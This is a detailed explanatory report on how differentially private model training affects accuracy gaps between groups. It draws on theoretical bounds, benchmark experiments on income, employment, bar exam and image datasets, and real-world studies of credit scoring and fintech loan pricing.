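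Xu, Du and Wu (2020) link group size to clipping in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*. Smaller groups tend to have larger gradients, so clipping at a uniform threshold shrinks their gradients more. But a large group can also have large gradients if its data is complex, and Xu and colleagues caution against assuming that the smaller group always loses more accuracy.

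Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, divide the clipping term further, into the effect of shortening the average gradient and the effect of turning it. A higher learning rate can offset the shortening, but no learning rate can correct the turn. For the two borrowers, clipping shortens the average gradient to 30% of its length and turns it about 16 degrees towards the typical borrower's gradient. The angle to that gradient falls from 67 to 51 degrees, while the angle to the unusual borrower's gradient rises from 7 to 23 degrees.

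Noise is random in direction, so its errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but clipping can cause an error in the same direction at every step. Esipova and colleagues prove that misdirection harms one group more than another if clipping turns the overall gradient sufficiently further from the first group's gradient than from the second's. If clipping leaves the directions unchanged, larger gradients alone do not put a group at a disadvantage.

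They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with few examples of the digit 8 and no added noise. Accuracy on that digit was 93.5% when clipping could change only the gradient's length and 84.1% when it could change only the direction. For the well-represented digit 2, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%. These results support their explanation, but their formulas describe single steps, and they acknowledge that adding up these steps does not explain the final model's excessive risk.

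More data does not necessarily remove this bias. Suppose a model predicts one number for everyone, and the true value is 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the rest. Ordinary training with squared error settles on the average, which is 1. If clipping limits each person's gradient to a length of 1, training settles on about 0.11, because each person in the minority now affects the prediction no more than someone whose value is 1 away from it. This makes the prediction more accurate for the majority and less accurate for the minority, and the result is the same with a hundred records or a hundred million.

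### A limit on the change

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit on how much privacy can change a model's fairness. The proof uses the confidence margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If the model's parameters move by a distance d, a person's margin can change by at most L × d, where L depends on that person's data. Their prediction can change only if their margin was smaller than L × d.

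The share of a group whose predictions change is therefore at most d times the group's average of L divided by the size of the margin. This limits the change in the group's accuracy, and in fairness measures that depend on such accuracies. The other half of the proof limits d itself, the distance between the private model and the best non-private one. If F is the difference between a group and the whole population on a fairness measure, then with probability at least 1 − ζ,

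|F_private − F_non-private| ≤ χΛ √(32p ln(1.25/δ) ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε)

This version is for output perturbation, which trains a model normally and then adds noise once to the finished parameters. The model has p parameters and is trained on n records. Λ is the maximum length of any person's gradient, and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. χ combines the group's and the population's averages of L divided by margin size, so it is small when the model is confident about most people. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of records halves the bound, and doubling the number of parameters raises it by about 41%.

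Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound at ε = 1 for two datasets, with a 99% probability that it holds. For a model trained on 182,339 CelebA photographs, privacy could change the equalized odds measure by at most 9.8 percentage points on average across the two sexes. For one trained on 1,498,050 records from folktables, a collection of US census data, the limit was 0.26 points. They found the bounds became meaningful with about 100,000 records or more. They also trained 100 private models for each setting, and these stayed well within the bounds.

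The bound requires a strongly convex loss (μ above zero). Regularised logistic regression satisfies this, but neural networks generally don't. Mangold and colleagues prove a similar bound for a simple version of DP-SGD without clipping, because they assume that no gradient exceeds Λ. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the bias in the one-number example.

### How both kinds of result can be true

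Agarwal's theorem concerns models that must be fair every time, whatever the population. The bound from Mangold and colleagues allows a small chance of failure and guarantees only that the private model will be about as fair as the non-private one, which may itself be unfair.

The conflict with Sanyal and colleagues looks harder to resolve, because their gap persists even as the number of records grows without limit. In their setting, though, the number of rare subgroups grows at the same rate, so the typical rare subgroup never gets more records. In a regularised model that stores a separate parameter for each subgroup, a subgroup with one or two records out of n has little influence on training, and its margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Dividing by this margin makes χ grow in proportion to n, which cancels the n in the bound's denominator, so the bound remains true but no longer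 guarantees anything useful for the tail.

More data therefore helps much more when it adds records to existing groups than when each new batch mostly covers new kinds of people.

### A large lender and a small school district

For a lender with 3 million files and a simple model with about ten inputs, scaling the folktables figure by the number of records gives a bound of about 0.13 percentage points at ε = 1. If the model had 500 inputs and nothing else changed, the bound would be around 0.9 points. Both are small compared with the 5-point gap in the invented lending market.

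The lender should still check how often clipping affects each group, because the bound doesn't account for clipping. A lender that uses a neural network has no comparable guarantee. The total number of files can also be misleading. Three million files may include only five from a particular kind of borrower, and at ε = 0.1 the lemma of Sanyal and colleagues could apply to those five if other borrowers' records are of little use in predicting their risk.

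For a school district with 5,000 pupils, the same scaling gives a limit of about 78 percentage points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The bound is loose, so a large gap may not appear, but the mathematics does not rule one out. The district would therefore have to measure the gap, and the measurement would be imprecise because some groups would have few pupils.

Simple statistics are much easier for the district to protect than predictions. At ε = 1, a private dropout rate for 150 pupils learning English has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A predictive model has to spread the same privacy budget over many parameters or training steps. Reducing its inputs from 100 to 4 would only divide the bound by five. Pooling records with nine similar districts would divide it by ten, but would mean sharing pupils' data more widely before training.

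### Which causes are necessary

Yao and Juarez searched for research on private training and group disparities and tried to draw a causal explanation from it. They reviewed more than 200 results and kept 20 studies. For each proposed cause, they asked whether privacy could widen a gap between groups without it.

The survey considers noise necessary for privacy to affect groups unequally, because differential privacy requires it. It considers clipping unnecessary, because output perturbation can affect groups unequally without it. A small dataset and unequal distances to the decision boundary are also likely to be necessary, according to the survey, but group imbalance is not, mainly because experiments have found widening gaps on balanced data. The survey acknowledges that the studies are few and use very different settings, and that there is little evidence on how the causes interact.

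They then infer that, with privacy noise, a small dataset and unequal distances to the boundary are likely to be sufficient together. This does not follow, because conditions that are each necessary may still not be sufficient together.

The lender with the moving cutoff provides a counterexample. Suppose group A has nobody near the cutoff and group B has 100 people just above it, half of whom would repay. Without noise, the lender approves all 100 and is right about the 50 who would repay. If noise raises the cutoff, the lender refuses all 100 and is right about the 50 who would default. The accuracy gap between the groups stays the same, but the selection rate gap changes. Whether these causes are sufficient therefore depends partly on the measure. It also depends on the privacy budget, ε, because even a small dataset needs very little noise when ε is large enough.

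The claims about necessity also need qualifying. The populations in Sanyal and colleagues' theorems produce a gap however large the dataset becomes, so the number of records per subgroup has to be small, but the dataset does not. Clipping can also produce a gap at any dataset size, as the one-number example shows, and it would do so without noise. Noise is necessary there only to make the training private.

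Privacy noise can cause more errors in one group even when both groups are equally far from the decision boundary. Suppose everyone in two groups has a score 0.2 above the cutoff and would repay, but people in group B have input vectors twice as long. The same noise in the model's parameters then moves their scores twice as far. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the lender wrongly refuses about 2% of group A and 16% of group B on average. The useful measure is each person's distance from the cutoff relative to the noise in their own score.

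## Controlled experiments with private training

The theory explains why private training can reduce accuracy more for one group than another, but it rarely predicts by how much. In the experiments below, researchers measured the loss by training models with and without privacy on the same public datasets. No employer, university or lender used any of the models to make decisions.

### Faces, tweets and digits

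Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) provided the first evidence in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a model to tell men from women in 30,000 photographs, of which only 500 showed people with darker skin. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned people. They also trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on the African-American English ones. The task was partly artificial, though, because the researchers had given about 90% of the tweets an emoji that hinted at the answer, to speed up training.

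Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then used handwritten digits to separate the effects of clipping and noise. They kept only 500 examples of the digit 8, about a twelfth as many as for each other digit. Without privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered this to 93%, but using both lowered it to 77%, a much larger drop than the two separate losses combined. Accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%. The researchers suggest that the gradients for the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise until clipping shortened them to about the size of the noise.

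Xu and colleagues repeated this test with the same number of 8s and a similar privacy budget (ε = 6.55 instead of 6.23). Their private model recognised only 25% of the 8s, down from 93% without privacy. The data and the budgets were nearly the same, so most of the difference between 77% and 25% probably comes from other details of the training.

In *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020), Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained models to detect smiles on sets of 30,000 CelebA photographs, varying the share of men from 0.1% to 30%. With 30% men, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points at both the stricter privacy budget (ε = 4.98) and the looser one (ε = 16.2). With 0.1% men, or 30 images, it widened the gap by 52 points at the stricter budget and 19 at the looser one. Between these extremes, the degree of imbalance made little difference.

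The strictest budget, ε = 1.15, usually left the gap closest to that of the non-private model. Farrand and colleagues think this is because the model performed so poorly for everyone. When men made up 10% of the data, its overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 92% without privacy, on a task where guessing would score 50%.

### When the larger group loses more

In these early tests the rare group usually lost more accuracy, which suggested that imbalance was the cause. Xu and colleagues found evidence against this on two census datasets. In one of them, Adult, the task is to predict from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Adult has about twice as many men as women, but at ε = 3.1, accuracy fell by 7.4 points for men (from 76.1% to 68.7%) and by 2.8 points for women (from 91.2% to 88.4%).

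The other dataset came from a Dutch census and had almost equal numbers of men and women. Without privacy, the model was slightly more accurate for men. At ε = 2.66, men's accuracy fell by 15.3 points and women's by 4.7. Men also lost more accuracy on Adult, where they were the larger group and the model was less accurate for them even without privacy. They had the larger gradients in both datasets. Esipova and colleagues treat these findings as counterexamples to the early hypothesis that unbalanced data causes the unequal loss.

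The Adult result may also have a simpler explanation. About 69% of the men and 88% of the women in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be right for those percentages of men and women. The private model's accuracy was almost exactly the same, so it probably predicted a low income for nearly everyone. If so, it failed to identify high earners of either sex, and men lost more accuracy mainly because a larger share of them were high earners.

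In any dataset where the groups have different outcome rates, a model that gives everyone the same answer has an accuracy gap equal to the difference between those rates, which is 19 points here. A private model that has learned little can therefore show a wide accuracy gap even if it treats the two groups identically.

### Income, employment and the bar exam

The most useful evidence for hiring, education and lending comes from Demelius and colleagues, who tested private training on six datasets at ε = 5. Three cover income (Adult), employment status (ACSEmployment) and whether US law students passed the bar exam (LSAC). A fourth covers re-arrest (Compas), and the other two contain images.

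For each dataset, the researchers looked for the training settings that gave the best accuracy without privacy. They then trained a private model with the same settings and whichever of three clipping thresholds worked best. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts and training five models, each without a different part. The results are averages over the five models, all tested on the same separate set of records. Each cell in the table gives the figure without privacy, then the figure with it. Gaps are in percentage points.

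| Task and groups compared | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: women and men | 85.6% → 84.9% | 11.3 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 8.2 |
| Employment: with and without vision difficulties | 83.3% → 83.2% | 0.8 → 0.5 | 41.8 → 47.7 |
| Bar exam: women and men | 85.8% → 82.4% | 2.0 → 2.2 | 4.1 → 0.6 |
| Re-arrest: women and men | 65.3% → 54.6% | 4.9 → 11.5 | 24.4 → 7.3 |
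| Sex from photographs: with and without eyeglasses | 96.1% → 93.8% | 5.4 → 9.1 | 17.1 → 26.9 |
| Digits: 2 and 8 | 97.8% → 89.8% | 8.8 → 33.4 | not applicable |

Private training changed the accuracy gap by less than one point on data about income, employment and the bar exam. It widened the gap by almost 4 points on photographs. On digits, it widened the gap by almost 25 points after the researchers had removed about 90% of the 8s. The image results are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a group would lose in a model trained on tables of applicants' or borrowers' details.

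The employment result is worrying despite the small loss of accuracy. The equalized odds gap grew by 6 points, although overall accuracy fell by only about 0.15 points and the accuracy gap did not widen. People with vision difficulties make up only about 2% of the data, so a 5-point drop in accuracy for this group would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The equalized odds gap can grow while a group's accuracy stays the same. For example, suppose 25 of 100 people with vision difficulties have jobs. The non-private model misses 12 of those 25 and wrongly predicts jobs for 6 of the other 75, while the private model misses 14 and wrongly predicts jobs for 4. Both models make 18 mistakes, so both are 82% accurate, but the share of employed people missed rises from 48% to 56%. The published figures do not separate the two kinds of error, but the selection rate gap widened from 38.5 to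 41.4 points, which is consistent with this explanation. If a recruiter's model changed in this way, checking accuracy by group would not reveal that it was overlooking more qualified disabled people.

Private training almost eliminated the equalized odds gap between women and men in the bar exam predictions, probably because the private model predicted a pass for nearly everyone. About 80% of both women and men in the data passed, so a rule that predicts a pass for everyone is about 80% accurate for each sex and has no equalized odds gap. The non-private model was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than this rule, which ignores students' records. The private model was only 2.4 points more accurate, so privacy removed more than half of the model's advantage. The private model would be little help to a law school trying to find students who need extra teaching.

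An even clearer case is the private income model trained with a badly chosen clipping threshold. It could still rank people fairly well by income, with an AUC of 0.81, but it predicted a high income for nobody, so its selection rate gap and equalized odds gap were both exactly zero.

Demelius and colleagues also compared gaps in AUC, precision (the share of favourable predictions that are correct) and other measures. Across the six datasets, private training significantly widened 29 of the 65 gaps they could test. They did not correct for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only about three such results. Many of the comparisons use the same models, so the 29 results are not independent. The five models in each average were also tested on the same records, so the significance tests do not account for chance differences in who those records described. This is a particular concern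 for people with vision difficulties, because the data include so few of them. The researchers also tried privacy budgets of 0.5, 1 and 10 on three of the datasets, and the results were as expected.

### The dispute over tuning

Before training, an engineer chooses settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the clipping threshold. Choosing them by trial and error is called tuning. *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) argues that most earlier experiments put private models at a disadvantage by giving them settings that suited non-private ones. If so, poor tuning might have caused some of the harm that researchers attributed to privacy.

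The researchers used five datasets, two about income and one each about employment, the bar exam and re-arrest. On each dataset, they compared a non-private model, a private model with the same settings and a private model with settings chosen for private training. They divided people into subgroups by both sex and race and measured the difference between the best and worst subgroup results.

On ACS Income, a newer census dataset, the equalized odds gap was 44 points without privacy, 85 points in the private model with borrowed settings, and 38 points in the private model with its own tuned settings. The tuned model's AUC was close to the non-private model's (0.882 against 0.888), so its smaller gap did not come from a general failure to distinguish high earners from low ones. The tuned private models had smaller selection rate gaps than the non-private models on all five datasets and smaller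 equalized odds gaps on four. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that differential privacy does not systematically widen disparities.

Their results were less favourable on AUC. The AUC gap was smaller in the tuned private model on three datasets, but it grew from 0.126 to 0.184 on Adult and from 0.044 to 0.058 on the bar exam. Measuring the gap between the best and worst subgroups also gives a lot of weight to very small groups. For example, the Adult test data includes only 60 Native American women, few of whom probably had high incomes. The tuned private model for Adult had an equalized odds gap of exactly 80 points in all ten training runs, which suggests that the gap depended on the predictions for a handful of people.

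Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison with two groups per dataset and added accuracy as a measure. They tried 384 combinations of settings for each of the smaller tables and 150 for each of the other datasets. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets. On the re-arrest data, it raised accuracy from 54.6% to 64.8%, almost as high as without privacy, and reduced the accuracy gap from 11.5 points to 2.7, below the non-private model's 4.9. On Adult, tuning brought the equalized odds gap back to its non-private level, but the accuracy gap fell only from 12.0 to 11.8 points.

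On the employment data, tuning did not significantly narrow any gap. The equalized odds gap for people with vision difficulties was 47.7 points before tuning and 47.6 after. On the photographs, the accuracy gap stayed at about 9 points, compared with 5.4 without privacy. For the bar exam, the detailed results list an accuracy gap of 9.2 points after tuning. This may be a misprint, because the summary of the same results reports an improvement from 2.2 points.

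Demelius and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier results and found that private training with borrowed settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, Adult and ACS Income. Tuning removed the increase on ACS Income but not on Adult. On the other three datasets, there was no clear increase for tuning to reverse.

The two studies seem to disagree most about employment. In the 2023 study, the equalized odds gap fell from 59 points without privacy to 29 in the tuned private model, whereas in the later one it rose from 42 to 48. But the 2023 study compared people by sex and race, while the later one compared people with and without vision difficulties. They also used different samples and ranges of settings, so both results could be correct.

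The results suggest that tuning helps most when the untuned private model is poor. The untuned re-arrest model was barely more accurate than predicting that nobody would be re-arrested, which would be right about 52% of the time, so it had a lot of room to improve. The untuned employment model was already almost as accurate as the non-private one. Better settings could do little for its overall accuracy, and they did not reverse the harm to a small group. An employer or lender therefore has good reason to tune a private model, but should still check its accuracy for each group afterwards.

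Tuning for accuracy alone may be enough for that first step. In most datasets, more accurate private models tended to have smaller accuracy gaps, and the most accurate ones had similar gaps. Demelius and colleagues therefore doubt that tuning for both accuracy and fairness would improve the results much. Modified versions of DP-SGD are another option, but the one they retested was not reliably better for groups than the standard method.

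### Why tuning uses up privacy

Every trial run uses the training records, and so does the comparison that selects the best settings. Suppose a lender trains ten private models with different settings, each at ε = 5, and releases the one that best predicts its own borrowers' repayments. One unusual borrower might affect which model is released, so an accurate privacy guarantee has to include that influence as well as the borrower's effect on the released model itself. The simplest accounting adds up the budgets of all the runs, which gives a total of ε = 50 rather than 5.

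Santana de Oliveira and colleagues estimate a total ε of 27 for their procedure. In five-fold cross-validation, each record is used to train four of the five models, which contributes 4 × 5 = 20. They add 2 for the search among settings and 5 for training the final model. The estimate for the search relies on a theorem about randomised searches, but they also describe their search as exhaustive, so the true bound may be higher. The private model with borrowed settings performed worse on most measures than the tuned model trained at ε = 5, even though they gave it the full budget of 27 for its final training.

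A budget of 27 offers almost no formal protection, because the factor e^ε is then about 530 billion.

Borrowing settings from a non-private model does not avoid the problem, because the trial runs that produced those settings had no privacy protection and cannot be counted in the privacy budget. The ε = 5 that Demelius and colleagues report covers one training run but not the search before it. They acknowledge this and cite tests in which tuning leaked far less than the theoretical limits allow, and hardly anything when the attacker could not interfere with validation. Those tests suggest that a large leak is less likely in practice, but they do not restore the formal guarantee.

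Some methods make the search itself differentially private, although Demelius and colleagues say these need more work before they fit common practices such as cross-validation. A lender could also choose its settings on public data, which would not reduce its own borrowers' privacy, but those settings might not suit its borrowers.

### Loan defaults and course results

In *Differential Privacy for Credit Risk Model*, Akkinepally and Sharma (2021) trained private models on about 39,000 actual loan records from Lending Club, a US online lender, using a commercial platform for private data analysis. They estimated each borrower's chance of default with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. To get the lender's total expected loss, they multiplied each borrower's chance of default by the amount the borrower would still owe and the share of it the lender would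 fail to recover, then added up the results.

Over eight runs, the actual loss averaged $8.3 million. The non-private models predicted $7.1 million on average and the private ones $7.0 million. Akkinepally and Sharma conclude that the two perform comparably, but they give no value for ε, so it is unclear how much privacy the lender would get. They also tested the models on the training records, which can make a model look better than it is. The private models were also less consistent. The actual loss exceeded their predictions by 4% to 28%, compared with 12% to 25% for the non-private models.

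Total loss is also a poor measure of how a model treats individual borrowers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two people each borrow $10,000, their true chances of default are 5% and 25%, and a default would lose the whole amount. The expected loss is $3,000. A model that gives both a 15% chance of default also predicts $3,000, but a lender using it might refuse the safer borrower or charge them too much. If safer borrowers in one group were more likely to be misjudged this way, the total would not reveal it. Akkinepally and Sharma did not compare groups.

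The evidence on students has the same gap. In *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy*, Liu, Shakya and colleagues (2025) predicted whether students would pass courses at the Open University, a distance-learning university in Britain. They used more than 30,000 records, a simple logistic regression model and privacy budgets from ε = 0.01 to 10,000. They added noise to the students' records, to the function that training minimises, or to the finished model's predictions, rather than using DP-SGD.

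Liu and colleagues found the best balance between accuracy and protection when they added noise to the predictions at ε = 0.1, where the loss of accuracy was close to zero. This is encouraging for universities with plenty of data, because 0.1 is a strict privacy budget. But the researchers measured only overall accuracy and how well an attacker could identify people in the training data, so their results do not show which students were affected by any loss of accuracy. They could have compared groups of students, because the data includes ages and where students live.

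*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) comes close to filling the gap. It applies DP-SGD to a credit dataset of 30,000 records, with sex as the protected attribute, and to law school data. However, it mainly examines whether some groups face a greater privacy risk than others, rather than whether their predictions get worse.

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, studied four varied tasks, including text classification. Privacy widened the gaps between groups under ordinary training, which minimises the average error, but narrowed them under training that concentrates on the group with the worst results. Hansen and colleagues think the noise and clipping may act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A model trained to focus on a small group could easily memorise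 that group's few examples, so it might benefit more from regularisation. The finding suggests that the effect of privacy depends on the training objective, but it does not show how a private language model would rank job applications.

No published experiment seems to have trained private models on recruitment records and compared the results by group. The employment data is only a substitute, because it records who has a job, which depends on health, childcare, local vacancies and past discrimination as well as on ability. A model that accurately predicts who has a job might still be bad at predicting who would do a job well.

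### How far the benchmarks are from real decisions

Adult, the income dataset, has a similar weakness, because having a high income is not the same as repaying a loan. It is also more than thirty years old. The bar exam data is closer to a real educational question, since law schools want to know which students will pass, but it comes from a study published in 1998.

The choice of groups can hide large disparities. For models trained without privacy on the bar exam data, Demelius and colleagues found a selection rate gap of only 0.3 points between women and men. When Santana de Oliveira and colleagues divided the students by both sex and race, the gap between the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates was 31 points. The finding that privacy barely changed the accuracy gap between women and men is therefore weak evidence of how it affects Black or Hispanic students. Neither study grouped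 people by age, which matters in both employment and lending.

Dataset size also limits the comparison. Adult has fewer than 50,000 records, so the effects might be smaller for a lender with millions of records and larger for a small school district.

Real decisions also depend on more than a prediction. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues counted a prediction as favourable when the model's score was above 0.5, but a lender sets its cutoff according to its costs, and an employer with three vacancies takes the top three candidates whatever their scores. A small change in the ranking near the cutoff could decide who gets the job while barely affecting the accuracy measured in these experiments. The selective labels problem also applies here, because Lending Club's repayment data covers only funded loans and the bar exam data covers only people admitted to law school.

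## Evidence from credit records and loan audits

The lending studies below examine models trained without differential privacy, so they show the gaps between groups that exist before privacy is added. They also use data on real applicants and loans, which most of the benchmark experiments lacked.

### Less reliable scores for some applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied anonymised credit reports from the credit bureau TransUnion, covering 50 million US consumers from 2009 to 2017. They linked the reports to property records, information on lenders and a marketing database. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. They tested VantageScore 3.0, one of the two most common credit scores in the United States.

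Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. About 91% of refused applicants had some other credit product. Default on another debt is a rough substitute for mortgage default. Among people who did get a mortgage, only 42% of those who defaulted on another debt also fell behind on the mortgage, and only 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage had defaulted on another debt.

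The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The score therefore ranks a defaulter above a non-defaulter about 14% of the time in the first group and 19% of the time in the second. The gap by income was wider, with an AUC of 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants. Caro and colleagues call this kind of disparity differential validity and want lending law to recognise it.

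### Why the scores are less reliable

The scoring model might cause the lower accuracy for minority applicants, for example because it mostly learned the majority's patterns. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from 219 variables in the credit reports of 364,979 mortgage applicants, about 23% of whom belonged to minorities. Their best model used XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, and its AUC was 0.047 lower for minority applicants than for others. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group (0.048) or gave the groups equal weight in training (0.046).

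The contents of the credit files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. In such a thin file, a single late payment from many years ago can lower the score disproportionately, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the study.

However, thin files are only part of the explanation. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by the thickness of their file, their past defaults and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in the groups' distribution across these categories explained 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income ones. Thin files with no past default were about equally common among minority and non-minority applicants (14% and 15%), but thin files with a serious default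 were much more common among minority applicants (24% and 11%).

The other half of the gap remained among people with similar files, mainly those who had never defaulted. For thin files with no past default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson suspected that the files were missing payday loans, but adding records of those loans did not narrow the gap. The gap may instead arise because a first default is harder to predict for people with less stable incomes, but Blattner and Nelson found only suggestive evidence for this. If so, giving everyone a thicker file would not make the scores equally reliable.

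### What equally precise scores would change

To estimate the effects of this unreliability, Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending. In the model, a credit score is the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random noise, and they estimate that the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. A lender that knows a score is noisy will give the score less weight and rely more on the average for the applicant's group. If the score were the lender's only information about an individual, these estimates imply that its estimate of creditworthiness would move 98% of the way from the group's average to the score for a non-minority applicant, but only 87% for a minority applicant. A good score therefore helps a minority applicant less. Real lenders are not allowed to use race in this way, but they can see how thin an applicant's credit file is.

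The model also needed data on how applicants near the approval cutoff repay. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve the poorer areas where they operate, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would usually have narrowly refused. Among these borrowers, about 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of non-minority borrowers defaulted, so lenders did not seem to hold minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk.

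Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's and their true risk stayed the same. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, while the rate for others stayed at 54.5%. This cut the gap almost in half, from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. Among refused minority applicants, the share who should have been approved fell from 9.7% to 6.0%. Among those approved, the share who should have been refused fell from 14.1% to 5.1%. Nearly half of the rise in approvals came from fewer wrongful refusals. Better information also let the simulated lenders use a lower cutoff without losing money.

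Low-income applicants gained much less from equal precision, which raised their approval rate by 0.8 percentage points, from 35.7% to 36.5%, and left a gap of 17 points. The paper's abstract says that equal precision could reduce disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half, but for approval rates this is true only of minority applicants. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the default rate among low-income borrowers near the cutoff was hard to measure.

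The published error rates also show wrongful refusals of low-income applicants rising from 6.2% to 8.6% as scores become more precise. This odd result may be a labelling mistake, because the two error rates for higher-income applicants swap places in the same simulation even though their scores did not change. The figures for minority applicants may also be mislabelled, but both of their error rates fall under either labelling.

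### Noise in the record and noise in the model

This simulation is the closest real-world parallel to the effect of privacy noise on lending. It changes how precisely a lender can judge one group while keeping the group's true risk constant, then measures the effect on approvals and mistakes. In reverse, it shows how noisier predictions could lower a group's approval rate by several percentage points. But private training would have an effect of that size only if it added about as much noise as minority applicants' credit files already contain.

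The parallel is limited because the noise in credit reports is in each applicant's record, whereas DP-SGD puts noise in the model used for every applicant.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a true repayment chance of 55%, and the lender's cutoff is 50%. If noise in their records shifts each person's score independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lender will wrongly refuse about 31 of them. If the applicants instead have identical files and the noise is in the model, with the same standard deviation, they all receive the same score. The lender then has a 31% chance of refusing all 100 and a 69% chance of refusing none. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same in both cases, but noise in the model can lead the lender to refuse every borrower of a given type.

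The two kinds of noise also have different remedies. Noise in a credit file affects the applicant at every lender that uses the file. Collecting more files from other people does not remove it, so the applicant needs a longer or fuller record. Noise from DP-SGD shrinks with more training data and differs between separately trained models. Clipping has no counterpart in the simulation because it causes systematic rather than random errors.

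Local differential privacy would be a closer match, because it puts separate noise in each applicant's record, as a thin credit file does.

### An audit of a fintech lender

Predictions can also be wrong for a group on average, which is a different fault from being imprecise. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) looked for this fault in 79,251 three-year personal loans a US online platform made in 2019. The average loan was about $9,400, at an annual rate of 19.6%. Software alone made every decision. The researchers had all the variables the platform's model used and each borrower's monthly repayments. They relied on estimates of race and gender based on names.

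They compared the groups by profit, an approach that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender matches each interest rate to the borrower's true risk, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. Unusually low profits on one group suggest that the lender charged that group too little for its risk. Default rates alone cannot show this, because a lender that judges everyone accurately will still see more defaults in a group with more high-risk borrowers.

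Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for loans to women. So the platform's pricing favoured Black borrowers and men. Women defaulted less often than men (10.5% against 11.8%) but paid almost the same average interest rate (19.6% against 19.7%).

Coots and colleagues found evidence against two innocent explanations for the pattern. The first was that the platform aimed for higher profits on riskier loans. This policy should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable, because both were among the riskier groups. The second was that Black borrowers and men might have been better at shopping around for cheap loans. But the pattern stayed the same when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted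 the first loan they requested.

A more likely cause is miscalibration, a mismatch between predicted and actual default rates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables. It clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, while its predictions for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men were accurate. The platform's real score probably had the same fault, because among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones, and women slightly less often than men.

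The study presents the miscalibration in graphs and gives no single figure for it. Adding race and gender to the researchers' model corrected the errors for every group, and the resulting changes show most clearly how large the errors were. With this correction, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. They would rise by about 1 point for White, Hispanic and Asian applicants and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

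The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from 1974, forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way, because the correction would treat applicants differently based on a protected characteristic. But a lender that left the model uncorrected might also break the law, because women would keep paying more than their risk justifies, which could count as disparate impact.

The audit covers one platform and tests prices, not approvals. If a lender refused good minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, this test would not detect the refusals.

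Other evidence on race supports the same conclusion. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (2026) reports that, among consumers with a credit score of 650, the later delinquency rate was 14 percentage points higher for Black consumers than for White consumers. The underlying study, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), links credit bureau records to census data for the whole population.

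A score can underestimate a group's risk on average and still overestimate the risk of its safest borrowers, so these results do not necessarily contradict Blattner and Nelson. In the mortgage data of Elzayn and colleagues, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of White borrowers fell 90 days behind within two years. Suppose the true default rates are 8% in one group and 2% in the other, and a model gives every applicant a 5% chance of default. The model underestimates the first group's average risk, but a borrower in that group whose true risk is 1% still looks five times as risky as they are.

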